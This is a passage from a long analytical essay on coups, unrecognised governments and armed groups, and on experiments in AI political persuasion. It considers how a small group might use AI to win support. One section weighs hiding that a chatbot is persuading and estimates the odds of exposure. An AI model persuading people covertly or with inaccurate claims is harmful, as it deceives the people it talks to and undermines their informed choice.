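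The AU got an election after more than four years, but Doumbouya won it, even though Article 25(4) should have barred him from running. The penalties may have made him keener to hold a vote, but they don't seem to have pushed him to hold one he could lose.

Mamadi Doumbouya addressed the UN General Assembly as an elected president on 23 September 2026 and discussed how the West uses the word "putschist", according to Afriquinfos' *Mamadi Doumbouya clarifie l’utilisation du terme « putschiste » par l’Occident en Afrique* (2026). He had also spoken there in September 2023, during the AU suspension, when he argued that leaders who cheat with constitutions to keep power are putschists too. His readmission to the AU therefore does not explain his access to the UN. The AU controls access to its own meetings, but the UN has its own procedure for filling seats, as Myanmar's rival governments found.

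### Gabon

In Gabon, General Brice Oligui Nguema took the same route in less than half the time. He overthrew President Ali Bongo on 30 August 2023, just after officials declared Bongo the winner of a disputed election. The AU suspended Gabon the next day. The Central African regional bloc also suspended it, but readmitted it in March 2024, before Gabon had held a new election. Oligui won the presidency in April 2025 with more than 90% of the vote, and the AU lifted its suspension later that month.

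Oligui's landslide doesn't prove fraud, since he might well have won a more open contest. Bongo's family had ruled Gabon for over 55 years, and many people celebrated its fall. But the AU's rule would have barred Oligui from running however popular he was.

### The states that left ECOWAS

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger responded to much heavier pressure from the West African bloc ECOWAS by leaving it. In January 2022, after Mali's junta proposed staying in power for several more years, ECOWAS closed its members' borders with the country and cut it off from the regional central bank. The embargo led the junta to promise a presidential election for February 2024, and ECOWAS lifted it in July 2022. The junta then had much less reason to hold the election on time, and it didn't take place.

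After Niger's coup in July 2023, ECOWAS imposed similar sanctions and threatened to use force. Mali sided with Niger, as did Burkina Faso, which had had two coups in 2022, and the three juntas formed the Alliance of Sahel States. In January 2024 they announced they were leaving ECOWAS, and the departure took effect a year later. The rulers of all three countries have since given themselves at least five more years in office without an election.

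This fits Thyne and Hitch's prediction that juntas under condemnation become more authoritarian. But all three countries were also fighting jihadist insurgencies, which gave the soldiers a reason, or at least an excuse, to stay in power. They could also get military help from Russia, which doesn't require elections in return. The AU's suspensions still apply, but a government that doesn't want the AU's approval can tolerate one for a long time.

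A ruler who escapes foreign pressure still has to worry about his own officers. Early on 29 August 2026, mutinous soldiers in Niger attacked the presidential palace, the airport and the state television station, which went off the air for over an hour, according to allAfrica's *Afrique*. The presidential guard retook the air base with help from Africa Corps, a Russian paramilitary force. An analyst interviewed in allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026) thought the attack had left the junta weaker and more dependent on Russia.

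The mutineers' aims remain unclear, so the attempt is poor evidence that sanctions had a delayed effect. But it complicates comparisons of how long juntas survive, because Niger's regime would be counted as having outlasted severe condemnation even though it might have fallen that day without help from foreign troops.

### Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau

Madagascar's coup of October 2025 followed weeks of protests led by young people. An army unit that had helped President Andry Rajoelina take power in 2009 sided with the protesters, and he fled. Parliament voted to impeach him, and the constitutional court invited the unit's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, to act as head of state, but the AU suspended the country anyway. Randrianirina promised elections within about two years, which would be by October 2027.

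The lawyer Chidi Anselm Odinkalu argues that popular uprisings in Africa are reactions to African institutions' failure to uphold all their rules on unconstitutional changes of government. Guinea under Condé is a clear example. If the AU punishes soldiers but ignores presidents who rewrite constitutions, citizens may see its rules as protection for incumbents and cheer for the soldiers.

Guinea-Bissau's army took power on 26 November 2025, shortly before the results of a presidential election were due. The AU and ECOWAS suspended the country, and the junta promised a one-year transition. Its leader, General Horta N'Tam, was supposed to hold elections on 6 December 2026, but on the anniversary of the coup he postponed them until 26 November 2028. He cited "an insufficiency of the technical, material and financial conditions", according to allAfrica's *Guinea Bissau* (2026).

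Four days later, the junta's transitional council revised its charter to let N'Tam and his prime minister stand, as allAfrica's *Guinée-Bissau : Les chefs de la transition éligibles à la présidentielle* (2026) reports. The junta had already pushed through constitutional changes that strengthened the presidency, despite opposition calls for a boycott, according to Africanews' *Guinea-Bissau delays elections for two years to 2028* (2026). Doumbouya had likewise removed the ban on his own candidacy before holding an election. N'Tam could see that the AU had accepted what Doumbouya did, though he may not be copying him deliberately.

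### Do elections launder coups?

João Lourenço, Angola's president, used the AU's summit on 14 February 2026, at the end of his year as AU chairman, to publicly rebuke governments that use elections to make a coup official. Doumbouya and Oligui attended as elected presidents, according to Benin Web TV's *Angola : l’Union africaine refuse d’avaliser le « blanchiment des putschs militaires »*, which also reported the rebuke. The summit passed no measure against the practice, and the AU had congratulated Doumbouya on his victory only weeks earlier.

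According to *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm* (2017), states had adopted a standard that excluded coup leaders from later politics, but only partly honoured it. For example, the African Union suspended Egypt in July 2013, after the army under Abdel Fattah el-Sisi overthrew the elected president, and readmitted it in June 2014, after Sisi won an election.

Defenders of readmission can reply that juntas need a reason to hold elections. *Electoral Reversals*, a working paper by Hein Goemans and Nikolay Marinov, found that before the end of the Cold War most successful coup leaders kept power, whereas 74% of coups after 1990 led to competitive elections. If the AU refused to readmit any country whose coup leader won, a leader who meant to stay in power would have little reason to hold an election.

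Both arguments can be right, because they concern different moments. Suppose power is worth 10 to an officer and good standing with the African Union (AU) is worth 3. A strict AU readmits his country only if he steps down. He would give up 10 to gain 3, so he stays and holds no election. A lenient AU accepts any election, so he holds one, wins it and ends up with both power and good standing, worth 13 in total.

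Suppose the same officer is still planning the coup. He gives it a 60% chance of success and counts failure as a loss of 16. If the AU is strict, the coup is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 16 = −0.4 to him, and he does not attempt it. If the AU is lenient, the coup is worth 0.6 × 13 − 0.4 × 16 = 1.4, and he goes ahead. Leniency that leads one junta to hold a vote can therefore encourage other officers to start a coup, though only those who were already close to trying.

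Nobody has measured which effect is larger. In the recent African cases, the prospect of readmission seems to have led rulers to hold elections, but not ones they could easily lose. The incentive would do more good if the AU cared less about whether a vote took place and more about who could stand and campaign. Sudan's case suggests that the vote itself still matters most to the AU. In February 2026, Egypt urged the AU to readmit Sudan's military government, suspended since 2021, but many members opposed this, and a diplomat told PressAfrik that elections had to come first. Sudan was in the middle of a civil war, so a credible vote was hardly possible.

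Outside pressure can sometimes keep a coup leader out of the next election, as Article 25(4) requires. After Madagascar's 2009 coup, foreign governments and the southern African regional bloc pressed both Andry Rajoelina, who had taken power, and the president he had overthrown not to run. Neither stood in the 2013 election. Outside powers largely agreed with one another, and Madagascar depended heavily on their aid. Even then, the exclusion lasted only one election, and Rajoelina won the presidency in 2018.

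## What have groups achieved without recognition?

A junta that the AU has suspended still inherits an army, a civil service and a state that everyone agrees exists. Other groups have ruled without those advantages. Somaliland, a breakaway region of Somalia, went without foreign recognition, but most of its own people accepted it. Somalia's transitional government held the country's UN seat but lacked broad acceptance at home, and AU troops had to defend it in its own capital. The Islamic State had neither foreign recognition nor broad acceptance among the people it ruled, though some residents found its courts useful.

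| Group | What it controlled | Who accepted it | What it could not obtain | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somaliland | Most of a former British protectorate | Most of its clans, and Israel since 2025 | UN membership, international loans | Since 1991 |
| Somalia's transitional government | Parts of Mogadishu and a few other areas | The UN and most states | Obedience in most of Somalia | 2004–2012 |
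| The Taliban | Nearly all of Afghanistan | Russia, and an unknown share of Afghans | Reserves held abroad, a UN seat | Since 2021 |
| The Islamic State | Large parts of Iraq and Syria | Its members and some residents | Acceptance by any state | 2014–2017 in its main cities |
| Medellín's gangs | A few blocks each | Many residents, with reservations | Any legal right to govern | Often decades |
| Sealand | One disused sea fort | Its owners and their supporters | Recognition by any state | Since 1967 |
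| Minerva | A reef in the South Pacific | Its founders | Control of the reef | About five months in 1972 |

### Somaliland

In May 1991, after Somalia's dictator Siad Barre fell, the rebels who held the north-west declared it independent as Somaliland. In 1993, clan elders met for several months in the town of Borama, chose a president and agreed on how to disarm the militias. In 2003, a candidate won the presidential election by fewer than 300 votes out of about half a million, and the loser eventually accepted the result. Opposition candidates won the presidency in 2010 and 2024. Somaliland has had its own currency since 1994, though the notes have almost no use abroad and traders price many goods in dollars.

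The lack of recognition has mostly made money harder to get. Somaliland can't join the IMF or borrow from the World Bank as a state. Few international banks operate there, so importers often have to arrange payments through other countries. Nobody knows the total cost, because there is no recognised Somaliland to compare it with. Some investors came anyway, including the Dubai company DP World, which agreed in 2016 to put up to $442 million into the port of Berbera. Somalia's parliament voted to ban the company in 2018, but this had little effect because Somalia's government didn't control the port.

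On 26 December 2025 Israel became the first UN member to recognise Somaliland. The head of the African Union (AU) Commission rejected the move the same day, citing a 1964 decision that African states should keep the borders they inherited at independence, according to Nairobi Leo's *African Union Fires Back as Israel Recognizes Somaliland as Independent State*. Somaliland's supporters think this rule favours them, because they claim the borders of British Somaliland, which was independent for five days in 1960 before it joined the rest of Somalia. An AU fact-finding mission was sympathetic to this argument in 2005. But several AU members have separatist regions and fear the precedent.

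The AU's Peace and Security Council declared any attempt to alter a member's borders null and void, according to allAfrica's *African Union Condemns Israel's Recognition of Somaliland*. In February it called for the "immediate revocation" of Israel's recognition of Somaliland, Sputnik's *African Union Calls on Israel to Withdraw Its Recognition of Somaliland* (2026) reports. Israel and Somaliland still exchanged ambassadors. But in September a Somali minister said that no broad wave of recognition had followed, according to allAfrica's *Somalia Urges Arab States to Block Wider Recognition of Somaliland* (2026). In November Somalia's government protested about an Israeli embassy building in Hargeisa, Somaliland's capital, Anadolu Ajansı's *Somali'den İsrail'in Somaliland'daki diplomatik girişimlerine tepki* reports.

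Somaliland's acceptance at home also has limits. Its government had claimed the eastern city of Las Anod for three decades, but many people around the city want to belong to Somalia. In 2023 local clan fighters, who had never agreed to be governed from Hargeisa, drove Somaliland's army out of the area. Somalia now counts it as part of a new Northeast State. *Somaliland and Sovereignty in the Horn and the Red Sea Region* (2026), a Black Agenda Report commentary hostile to secession, welcomes the new state's victory.

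### The Taliban

The Taliban first ruled most of Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001, and during that time Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognised them. They returned to power in August 2021 after a twenty-year insurgency. By then they had tens of thousands of fighters and a network of courts that had been settling rural disputes for years.

The Taliban have collected taxes effectively. Their government raised 200.9 billion afghanis, or about $3 billion, in the first nine months of the 2025 fiscal year, 15.1% more than a year earlier, according to World Bank figures reported by Amu TV. For all of 2025, domestic revenue reached 19.8% of GDP, according to DevelopmentAid's *Afghanistan's economy grows modestly as living standards decline*. But foreign grants had paid for about three-quarters of the previous government's public spending, and taxes have not fully replaced that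 money. The World Bank (2026) has provided close to $2 billion since the takeover and describes the money as support for the Afghan people.

Like the shopkeeper's payment to the committee, these taxes are poor evidence of legitimacy. Obedience to the Taliban's ban on opium poppies, announced in 2022, is poor evidence too. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that the area under poppies fell by 95% in a year, from 233,000 to 10,800 hectares, and that farmers lost more than $1 billion in income, so most of them probably did not want to stop.

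The Taliban also lost access to about $9 billion of central bank reserves abroad, including $7 billion in the United States. In 2022 the US government moved half of that $7 billion into a Swiss-based trust that the Taliban don't control. Relatives of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001, who had won court judgments against the Taliban, tried to collect from the other half. In 2023 a federal judge in New York turned them down, partly because he would have had to find that the Taliban were Afghanistan's government, which he had no power to do. Non-recognition therefore helped keep the money from the Taliban's creditors as well as from the Taliban.

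Russia recognised the Taliban on 3 July 2025. TRT World's *Russia recognises Taliban rule* attributes the decision partly to Russia's wish for an ally against the Islamic State's regional branch, which had attacked a Moscow concert hall in 2024. No other state had done so by November 2026, according to IANS's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026), although China, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan had accepted Taliban ambassadors.

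Many other governments deal with the Taliban when they need something. Khaleej Times' *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban builds diplomacy despite lack of recognition* (2026) reports that a Taliban delegation went to Brussels in June 2026 to discuss the return of failed asylum-seekers with 15 EU countries. Germany reportedly approved visas for four Taliban diplomats in November, though German officials have insisted that such cooperation isn't recognition, according to Ariana News' *Germany reportedly approves visas for four new Afghan diplomats* (2026). Such arrangements are easy to withdraw. That same month, Pakistan left the Taliban out of a regional ministers' meeting, citing its lack of recognition, but Iran invited the group to the summit afterward, according to ABNA's *ECO Summit and Taliban* (2026). Foreign investors have also been wary of the Taliban.

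### The Islamic State

The Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014 and declared a caliphate later that month. At its height it ruled perhaps eight million people. It didn't seek recognition from other states, because it rejected the idea that the world should be divided into states.

Islamic State adapted the Islamic alms tax, taking 2.5% of traders' wealth each year and 10% of crops, or 5% if the farmer had to pay for irrigation. It also collected customs duties, fines and charges for services. *Caliphate in Decline* (Heißner, Neumann and colleagues, 2017) estimated that taxes and fees brought in $400 million to $800 million in 2015. The range is wide because outsiders had to assemble the figures from incomplete information. The report put the group's total income at up to $1.9 billion in 2014 but no more than $870 million in 2016, largely because it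 had lost much of the territory it taxed.

Much of the Islamic State's administration existed before the group declared its caliphate. The group ordered municipal employees back to work, and the Iraqi government kept paying civil servants in Mosul until mid-2015, while the Islamic State took a share of their wages. A group can therefore keep an office running for a while even if the staff hate it and someone else pays them.

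Islamic State's courts ordered executions and amputations, but they also heard ordinary disputes over debts and property, and some residents found them quicker and less corrupt than the old ones. In *Competitive Governance and Displacement Decisions Under Rebel Rule*, Mara Revkin (2021) used a survey of 1,458 people from Mosul and found that those who thought the group had governed better than the Iraqi state were more likely to have stayed in the city. This suggests that its services won it some toleration. However, leaving was dangerous and expensive, and people interviewed after the group's defeat had to be careful about what they said.

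An international coalition helped Iraqi and Syrian forces take back Mosul in July 2017 and Raqqa, the Islamic State's Syrian capital, that October. The group lost its last village in 2019. Everyone in Mosul had to use its stamp in 2015, but by 2018 documents bearing that stamp were worthless or even harmful to the people who held them. Iraqi officials don't accept the birth and marriage certificates the group issued, so many children born under its rule have struggled to prove who they are.

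### Why do armed groups build courts?

In *Rebelocracy* (2016), Ana Arjona studied how guerrillas and paramilitaries treated communities during Colombia's civil war. She argues that a group expecting to leave a village soon has little reason to do more than loot it, but one expecting to stay wants order, because people who follow predictable rules are easier to tax and watch. Courts are especially useful for this. Two farmers who bring a boundary dispute to the rebels don't need to go to the government, and the rebels learn who is quarrelling with whom.

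Arjona found that armed groups that planned for the long term usually tried to regulate most of local life, which she calls rebelocracy. They limited themselves to collecting taxes and controlling security if civilians were likely to resist anything more. Resistance depended largely on the institutions a community already had. People who had an effective way of settling disputes, and considered it legitimate, did not need a rebel judge and could organise against one. In a village where a lawsuit took six years, people had reason to value a guerrilla commander who decided the case within a week.

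Zachariah Mampilly's *Rebel Rulers* (2011) compares three insurgencies. One, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, ran its own courts and police but relied on teachers and health workers whom the Sri Lankan government continued to pay. Another, in eastern Congo, held a large territory from 1998 to 2003 but never built much of an administration. Many residents regarded it as a front for Rwanda, and it had little of the local cooperation it needed to run the towns it held by force.

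### Medellín's gangs

Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, has a well-funded government and more than 350 street gangs, known as combos. A typical combo has 15 to 40 salaried members, so it is much closer in size to the twelve than a rebel army is. For *Gang rule* (2024), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups and surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses in 2019.

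The combos make most of their money from drug sales, but many also break up fights, collect debts and punish thieves. In 31% of the neighbourhoods surveyed, residents said the combo responded to such problems more often than the state did. They also found it easier to contact and faster to arrive. Many combos charge a weekly fee of about $1 per household or $2 per business, although most people don't pay one. Around half the respondents expected threats or violence if they refused to pay.

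The combos scored 0.43 for legitimacy and the state scored 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined trust, fairness and satisfaction. Only 46% of respondents agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the combo. Some of the others were satisfied with its work, and some feared what might replace it.

One would expect gangs to govern less where the state is closer, but this is hard to test because police stations and gangs may both be more common in busy areas. Blattman and colleagues therefore studied the effects of Medellín's decision to redraw its districts in 1987. Some blocks had to start using police and municipal offices farther away than those serving blocks just across the new border. The city then increased its security spending almost twenty-fold over two decades. The researchers compared about 570 pairs of nearby blocks on opposite sides of these borders.

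Being 400 metres closer to the state's offices (the median difference) raised reported gang governance by about 24%. State governance rose by about 11%, but this could have been due to chance. The gangs' response was strongest where geography and other early data predicted high drug profits. Combo leaders' explanation was that a quiet street gives the police less reason to visit and that grateful neighbours don't inform.

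The researchers' model expresses the change in gang rule when the state does slightly more as:

(λπ − γ) / (2β − δπ)

Here π is what the gang could earn from drugs and other rackets on a block it fully controlled, γ is how much state services reduce the price residents will pay the gang for protection, and λ is how much more gang rule helps protect the rackets when the state does more. β is how fast the price falls as the gang supplies more protection, and δ allows each extra bit of gang rule to protect the rackets more or less than the last. With invented values of λ = 0.1, γ = 0.5, β = 1 and δ = 0, a π of 2 gives (0.2 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.15, so the gang governs less as the state does more. A π of 10 gives (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25, so the gang governs more.

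The border comparison is strong evidence that state presence didn't push the gangs out, although nobody has block-level data on where they were before 1987. The evidence for the leaders' explanation is weaker. Gang rule didn't make residents more loyal on average. Near likely drug markets, the combos governed more on blocks closer to the state, but their legitimacy fell there, which suggests that a combo can expand its rule even as residents come to like it less. Keeping the police away remains the more likely motive, but the researchers had no data on police visits to test it.

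### Sealand and Minerva

Roy Bates, a former British army major, occupied a wartime gun platform off the Suffolk coast and declared it the Principality of Sealand in September 1967. A year later, an English court dismissed firearms charges against his family because the fort lay outside British waters. After armed men seized the platform in 1978, Bates recaptured it and held one of them prisoner. West Germany sent a diplomat to obtain the man's release. Bates claimed this amounted to recognition, but West Germany disagreed. Britain extended its territorial waters to cover the fort in 1987 but has left the family alone, and they sell noble titles.

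Michael Oliver, a property developer from Nevada, wanted to found a country without taxes, the Republic of Minerva, on a reef south of Fiji. His group dumped sand on the reef to raise it above the tide, declared independence in January 1972, issued coins and wrote to neighbouring governments. Tonga's king claimed the reef that June and sent an expedition to take down the flag. Other Pacific governments supported Tonga.

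Sealand has lasted many times longer than the Islamic State's rule, but mainly because Britain never thought it worth the trouble to evict the occupants of an old gun platform. When Tonga wanted Minerva, the founders had no army to stop it from taking the territory and no population to object.

### What could a dozen people repeat?

The groups that governed large populations had many armed members, deep local ties or both. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and governed eight million people, or roughly 270 residents per fighter. Medellín has 2.6 million people and 350 combos (street gangs), and if each combo has 27 members, the ratio is nearly the same. These figures are rough and the match is a coincidence, but at that ratio twelve people could control about 3,200 others, the population of a large village. AI could calculate every shopkeeper's tax in seconds, but people would still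 have to collect it from those who refuse to pay, unless armed robots could do so.

The combos also have advantages that twelve strangers couldn't copy by moving in. Combo leaders usually grew up in the neighbourhood, many of the gangs have existed for decades, and larger criminal organisations supply them with drugs and military support.

The twelve could copy some of the combo's services. Medellín's municipal offices close at night and on holidays, but the combo is available at all hours, as software is. The twelve could hear a quarrel about a wall at midnight and propose a fair settlement by morning. But a neighbour who loses before a combo complies partly because he fears its members, who know where he lives. The twelve would need both sides to agree in advance to accept the settlement, or a recognised court willing to enforce it.

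They could also charge for it. The half of Medellín's respondents who didn't expect threats thought a person who refused to pay would only lose the combo's protection, which would make the payment closer to a subscription than a tax. A deal like Berbera's is harder to repeat. DP World could ignore Somalia's parliament because Somaliland held the port, so the twelve would first need to hold something that investors wanted and nobody could take from them.

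If Arjona is right, the twelve would attract the most users where the existing courts are slow or corrupt. An armed group may already be settling disputes there, and it would have good reason to treat the twelve as a competitor.

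## Can AI persuade people to back a newcomer?

The twelve have no fighters and didn't grow up in the neighbourhood, but they could try to talk people into supporting them. A human canvasser can hold one conversation at a time, while an AI system can hold thousands. Several large experiments have measured how conversations with AI affect people's opinions, and a few have measured what people do afterwards.

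### Signing real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. Each participant exchanged typed messages with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model argued for a real petition, on a subject like nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of mother pigs. A control group instead discussed a non-political topic, such as recycling. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

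The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second, or about one extra signature for every five conversations. The second experiment compared eight approaches, including giving facts about the issue, stirring up moral outrage and helping the person plan when and how to act. Giving facts worked least well but still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best result, 23.7 points, came from letting the model mix the other approaches freely.

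The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.18 across the eight approaches and 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment. Correlations based on so few points are very imprecise (a standard calculation gives a range of about −0.6 to 0.8 for the 0.18 figure), so a real connection could exist. But the AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and it produced signatures mainly among those who did.

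This is a disadvantage for a newcomer, who has few sympathisers to mobilise. The twelve could try to persuade people with facts in one conversation and ask them to act in another, but the experiments did not test that sequence.

### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The debaters moved them by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

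Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The AI's average reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

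A group of twelve could therefore buy persuasive ability that used to require a large staff of good talkers. The town council it wants to replace could buy it too, and these experiments had only one persuader per conversation, so they did not test what happens when both sides try to persuade the same person. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants. A nurse may give more weight to a short message from her union representative than to 37 claims from a company she has never heard of.

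The AI also beat professional canvassers at raising money. The researchers recruited 18 of them from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

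A newcomer who wants steady obedience would have to keep persuading people, but a signature still counts after the signer loses interest, and a vote counts for the whole term. Denmark's Synthetic Party needed about 20,000 declarations of support to reach the ballot. If AI persuasion raised the share of people declaring support by 19.7 percentage points, as it did for signing a petition about pigs, about 100,000 conversations would produce that many. Declaring support for an unknown party is probably a bigger step than signing that petition, so more conversations would be needed. Even so, collecting such declarations is the most promising use of AI persuasion for a small group.

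### Choosing between candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with voters during national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a model randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. In conversations about policy, the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Czarnek told Science in Poland that these effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements.

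The effects were larger in the other two countries. In Canada, participants who had talked to the model supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who had talked to the model supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. Part of that gap arose because the pro-Poilievre model lowered support for Carney. The pro-Carney model raised support for him by 5.0 points among the people who talked to it, compared with their own answers beforehand.

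Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The twelve might therefore be able to argue their case openly, although people who agree to debate politics with a chatbot for a study may be unusually willing to listen.

All these candidates led or represented established political forces, and participants only had to choose between them. A fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, may be more relevant to a newcomer because many voters probably had no settled view on the measure. According to Scientific American, this experiment was smaller, with about 500 people, but produced the largest shift in opinion. If unfamiliarity was the reason, the twelve might find it easier to win people over than a famous politician would, but their opponents would find it just as easy to win those people back.

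### How many people will talk to it?

Suppose the twelve start a petition in a region of a million people, and 5% of them agree to a conversation. That makes 50,000 conversations, and an effect of 19.7 percentage points would add 9,850 signatures, from just under 1% of the population. An AI that matched the best approach in the petition experiments, at 23.7 points, would raise the total to 11,850. Doubling the share of people who agree to talk would instead raise it to 19,700.

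Even 9,850 signatures may be too optimistic. The petitions' aims included protecting trees and reducing child poverty, which many people in the UK already sympathise with. If only 2% of the 50,000 sympathised with the twelve, and only sympathisers acted, the same effect would yield 197 signatures.

The participants were also paid about £12 an hour. At that rate, a seven-minute conversation costs £1.40, so 50,000 of them would cost £70,000, or about £7 per extra signature. A rich group could easily afford this, but a local newspaper would probably describe it as paying people for their support.

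Ben Tappin, who worked on both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that the number of people who see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. For example, an ordinary message that persuades 1% of the 100,000 people it reaches wins over 1,000, while a message three times as persuasive that reaches 1,000 people wins over 30.

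This favours whoever already has an audience. A governing party has members, mailing lists and ministers whom television stations want to interview, and AI could make each of those contacts more effective. The twelve would have to get people's attention first, and phone companies and social networks try to block strangers who send a million messages. They would be in a much stronger position if they already ran a chatbot that millions of people consulted every day. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion could give power to the companies that build the models, because they can decide which positions their models argue for.

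### What people think of the organisation behind the chatbot

An organisation that uses AI to win an argument can still lose people's trust. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK named a political or social issue that mattered to them. They then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk to them. The description randomly varied whether they would talk to a person or a chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform them or to change their mind.

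The table shows how much each feature changed the average answer on a seven-point scale.

| Judgement | Chatbot instead of a person (US / UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 / −0.03 | −0.18 / −0.23 |
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Positive impact of the outreach | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
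| Wish to avoid future campaigns | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |

All the differences are statistically significant except three of the four for willingness to take part. Using a chatbot lowered people's opinion of the organisation by about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries, more than openly trying to change their minds did, but it had no detectable effect on their willingness to take part. A group that counted only its conversations would therefore miss the drop in opinion.

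The penalty for using AI was generally largest when the campaign only wanted to inform people. This matters to the twelve, who might expect people to object least to patient explanations of their plans.

The participants judged a description of the chatbot without talking to it, and the campaign always disagreed with them about something they cared about. They might not mind a chatbot that helped them renew a parking permit. Still, the result is consistent with Schilke and Reimann's experiments, in which people had less trust in professionals who admitted using AI.

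People can object to a chatbot only if they know about it. In the petition experiments, the researchers told the models to hide that they were trying to persuade, and in the contest with the debaters, nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A group that hid the same things could persuade people without the penalty, at least until somebody found out.

The more people the group talks to, the harder its campaign is to keep secret. Suppose each conversation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of publicly exposing the group, perhaps because the participant is a journalist or the model makes an odd mistake. The chance of exposure is then about 39% after 50,000 conversations and over 99% after 500,000. Lawmakers in several countries are also moving towards requiring campaigns to disclose their use of AI.

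Disclosing that AI wrote a message might not make its arguments less effective. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their influence on readers. A charity could therefore still win support for a new law, even if disclosure made people think a little less of the charity. But a newcomer seeking recognition needs people to think well of it.

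### A model of buying public support

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what happens when it becomes cheaper for an elite to change public opinion. In each period, the elite chooses between two policies and can carry out the one it wants only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can move public opinion, but the cost rises faster than the size of the change. In the paper's numerical examples, changing the share of supporters by *x* costs *k* × *x*², so moving 20% of the public costs four times as much as moving 10%.

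Suppose the right policy is worth 1 to the elite and *k* is 25. Raising support from 40% to 50% costs 25 × 0.1² = 0.25, so it is worth doing. From 30% it costs 1, so the elite only breaks even, and from 20% it costs 2.25, so the elite gives up. If AI reduces *k* to 4, raising support from zero to 50% costs only 4 × 0.5² = 1, so public opinion no longer limits what the elite can do.

Kunievsky's main result is that such an elite would like the public to be evenly divided, because it doesn't know which policy it will want next year. If 80% of people support the current policy and the elite changes its mind, it has to win over 30% of the public. If opinion is evenly split, it can get a majority for either policy by persuading very few people. In the model, a single elite therefore never moves opinion away from an even split, and it moves opinion towards one faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

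A rival elite changes this, because it can move an evenly divided public just as easily. With *k* at 25, an elite that raises support for its policy to 70% makes it unprofitable for the next elite to bring support back to 50%, so the first elite may prefer a more united public. With *k* at 4, it would need 100% support to be safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, the 50–50 split returns when persuasion is very cheap, even with two competing elites.

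The model is purely theoretical, and some of its assumptions fit the experiments badly. In the model, opinion stays where the last elite left it, whereas in the experiments most of the AI's effect on participants disappeared within ten months. If real shifts in opinion fade that quickly, the elite has to keep spending to maintain support. The model also leaves out any backlash against the elite for using AI. However, its rising cost of persuasion is a reasonable way to represent the reach problem, since the first 5% of people may be happy to talk and the last 50% may never answer.

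More importantly for the twelve, the elite in the model already governs. Once half the public agrees with a policy, it takes effect, and nobody questions the elite's right to decide. The twelve don't govern, so even if they persuaded 70% of a town that the harbour toll should be lower, the harbour master would still wait for the council to lower it.

### Would anyone obey?

These experiments measured whether people changed their opinions, signed petitions, donated, preferred a candidate or approved of a campaign's methods, but not whether they came to think a new body was entitled to command them. Most of the actions relied on institutions that people already recognised. The petitions came from established organisations such as Save the Children and the Woodland Trust, and voters could expect election officials to count their ballots.

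Someone's willingness to sign a petition is weak evidence that she would obey an authority. Signing takes a minute and an email address, for a cause she mostly likes, while accepting an authority means paying a tax she thinks is too high or closing her stall when it refuses her a licence. She also has to consider what her neighbours will do, which she can't learn from a private conversation.

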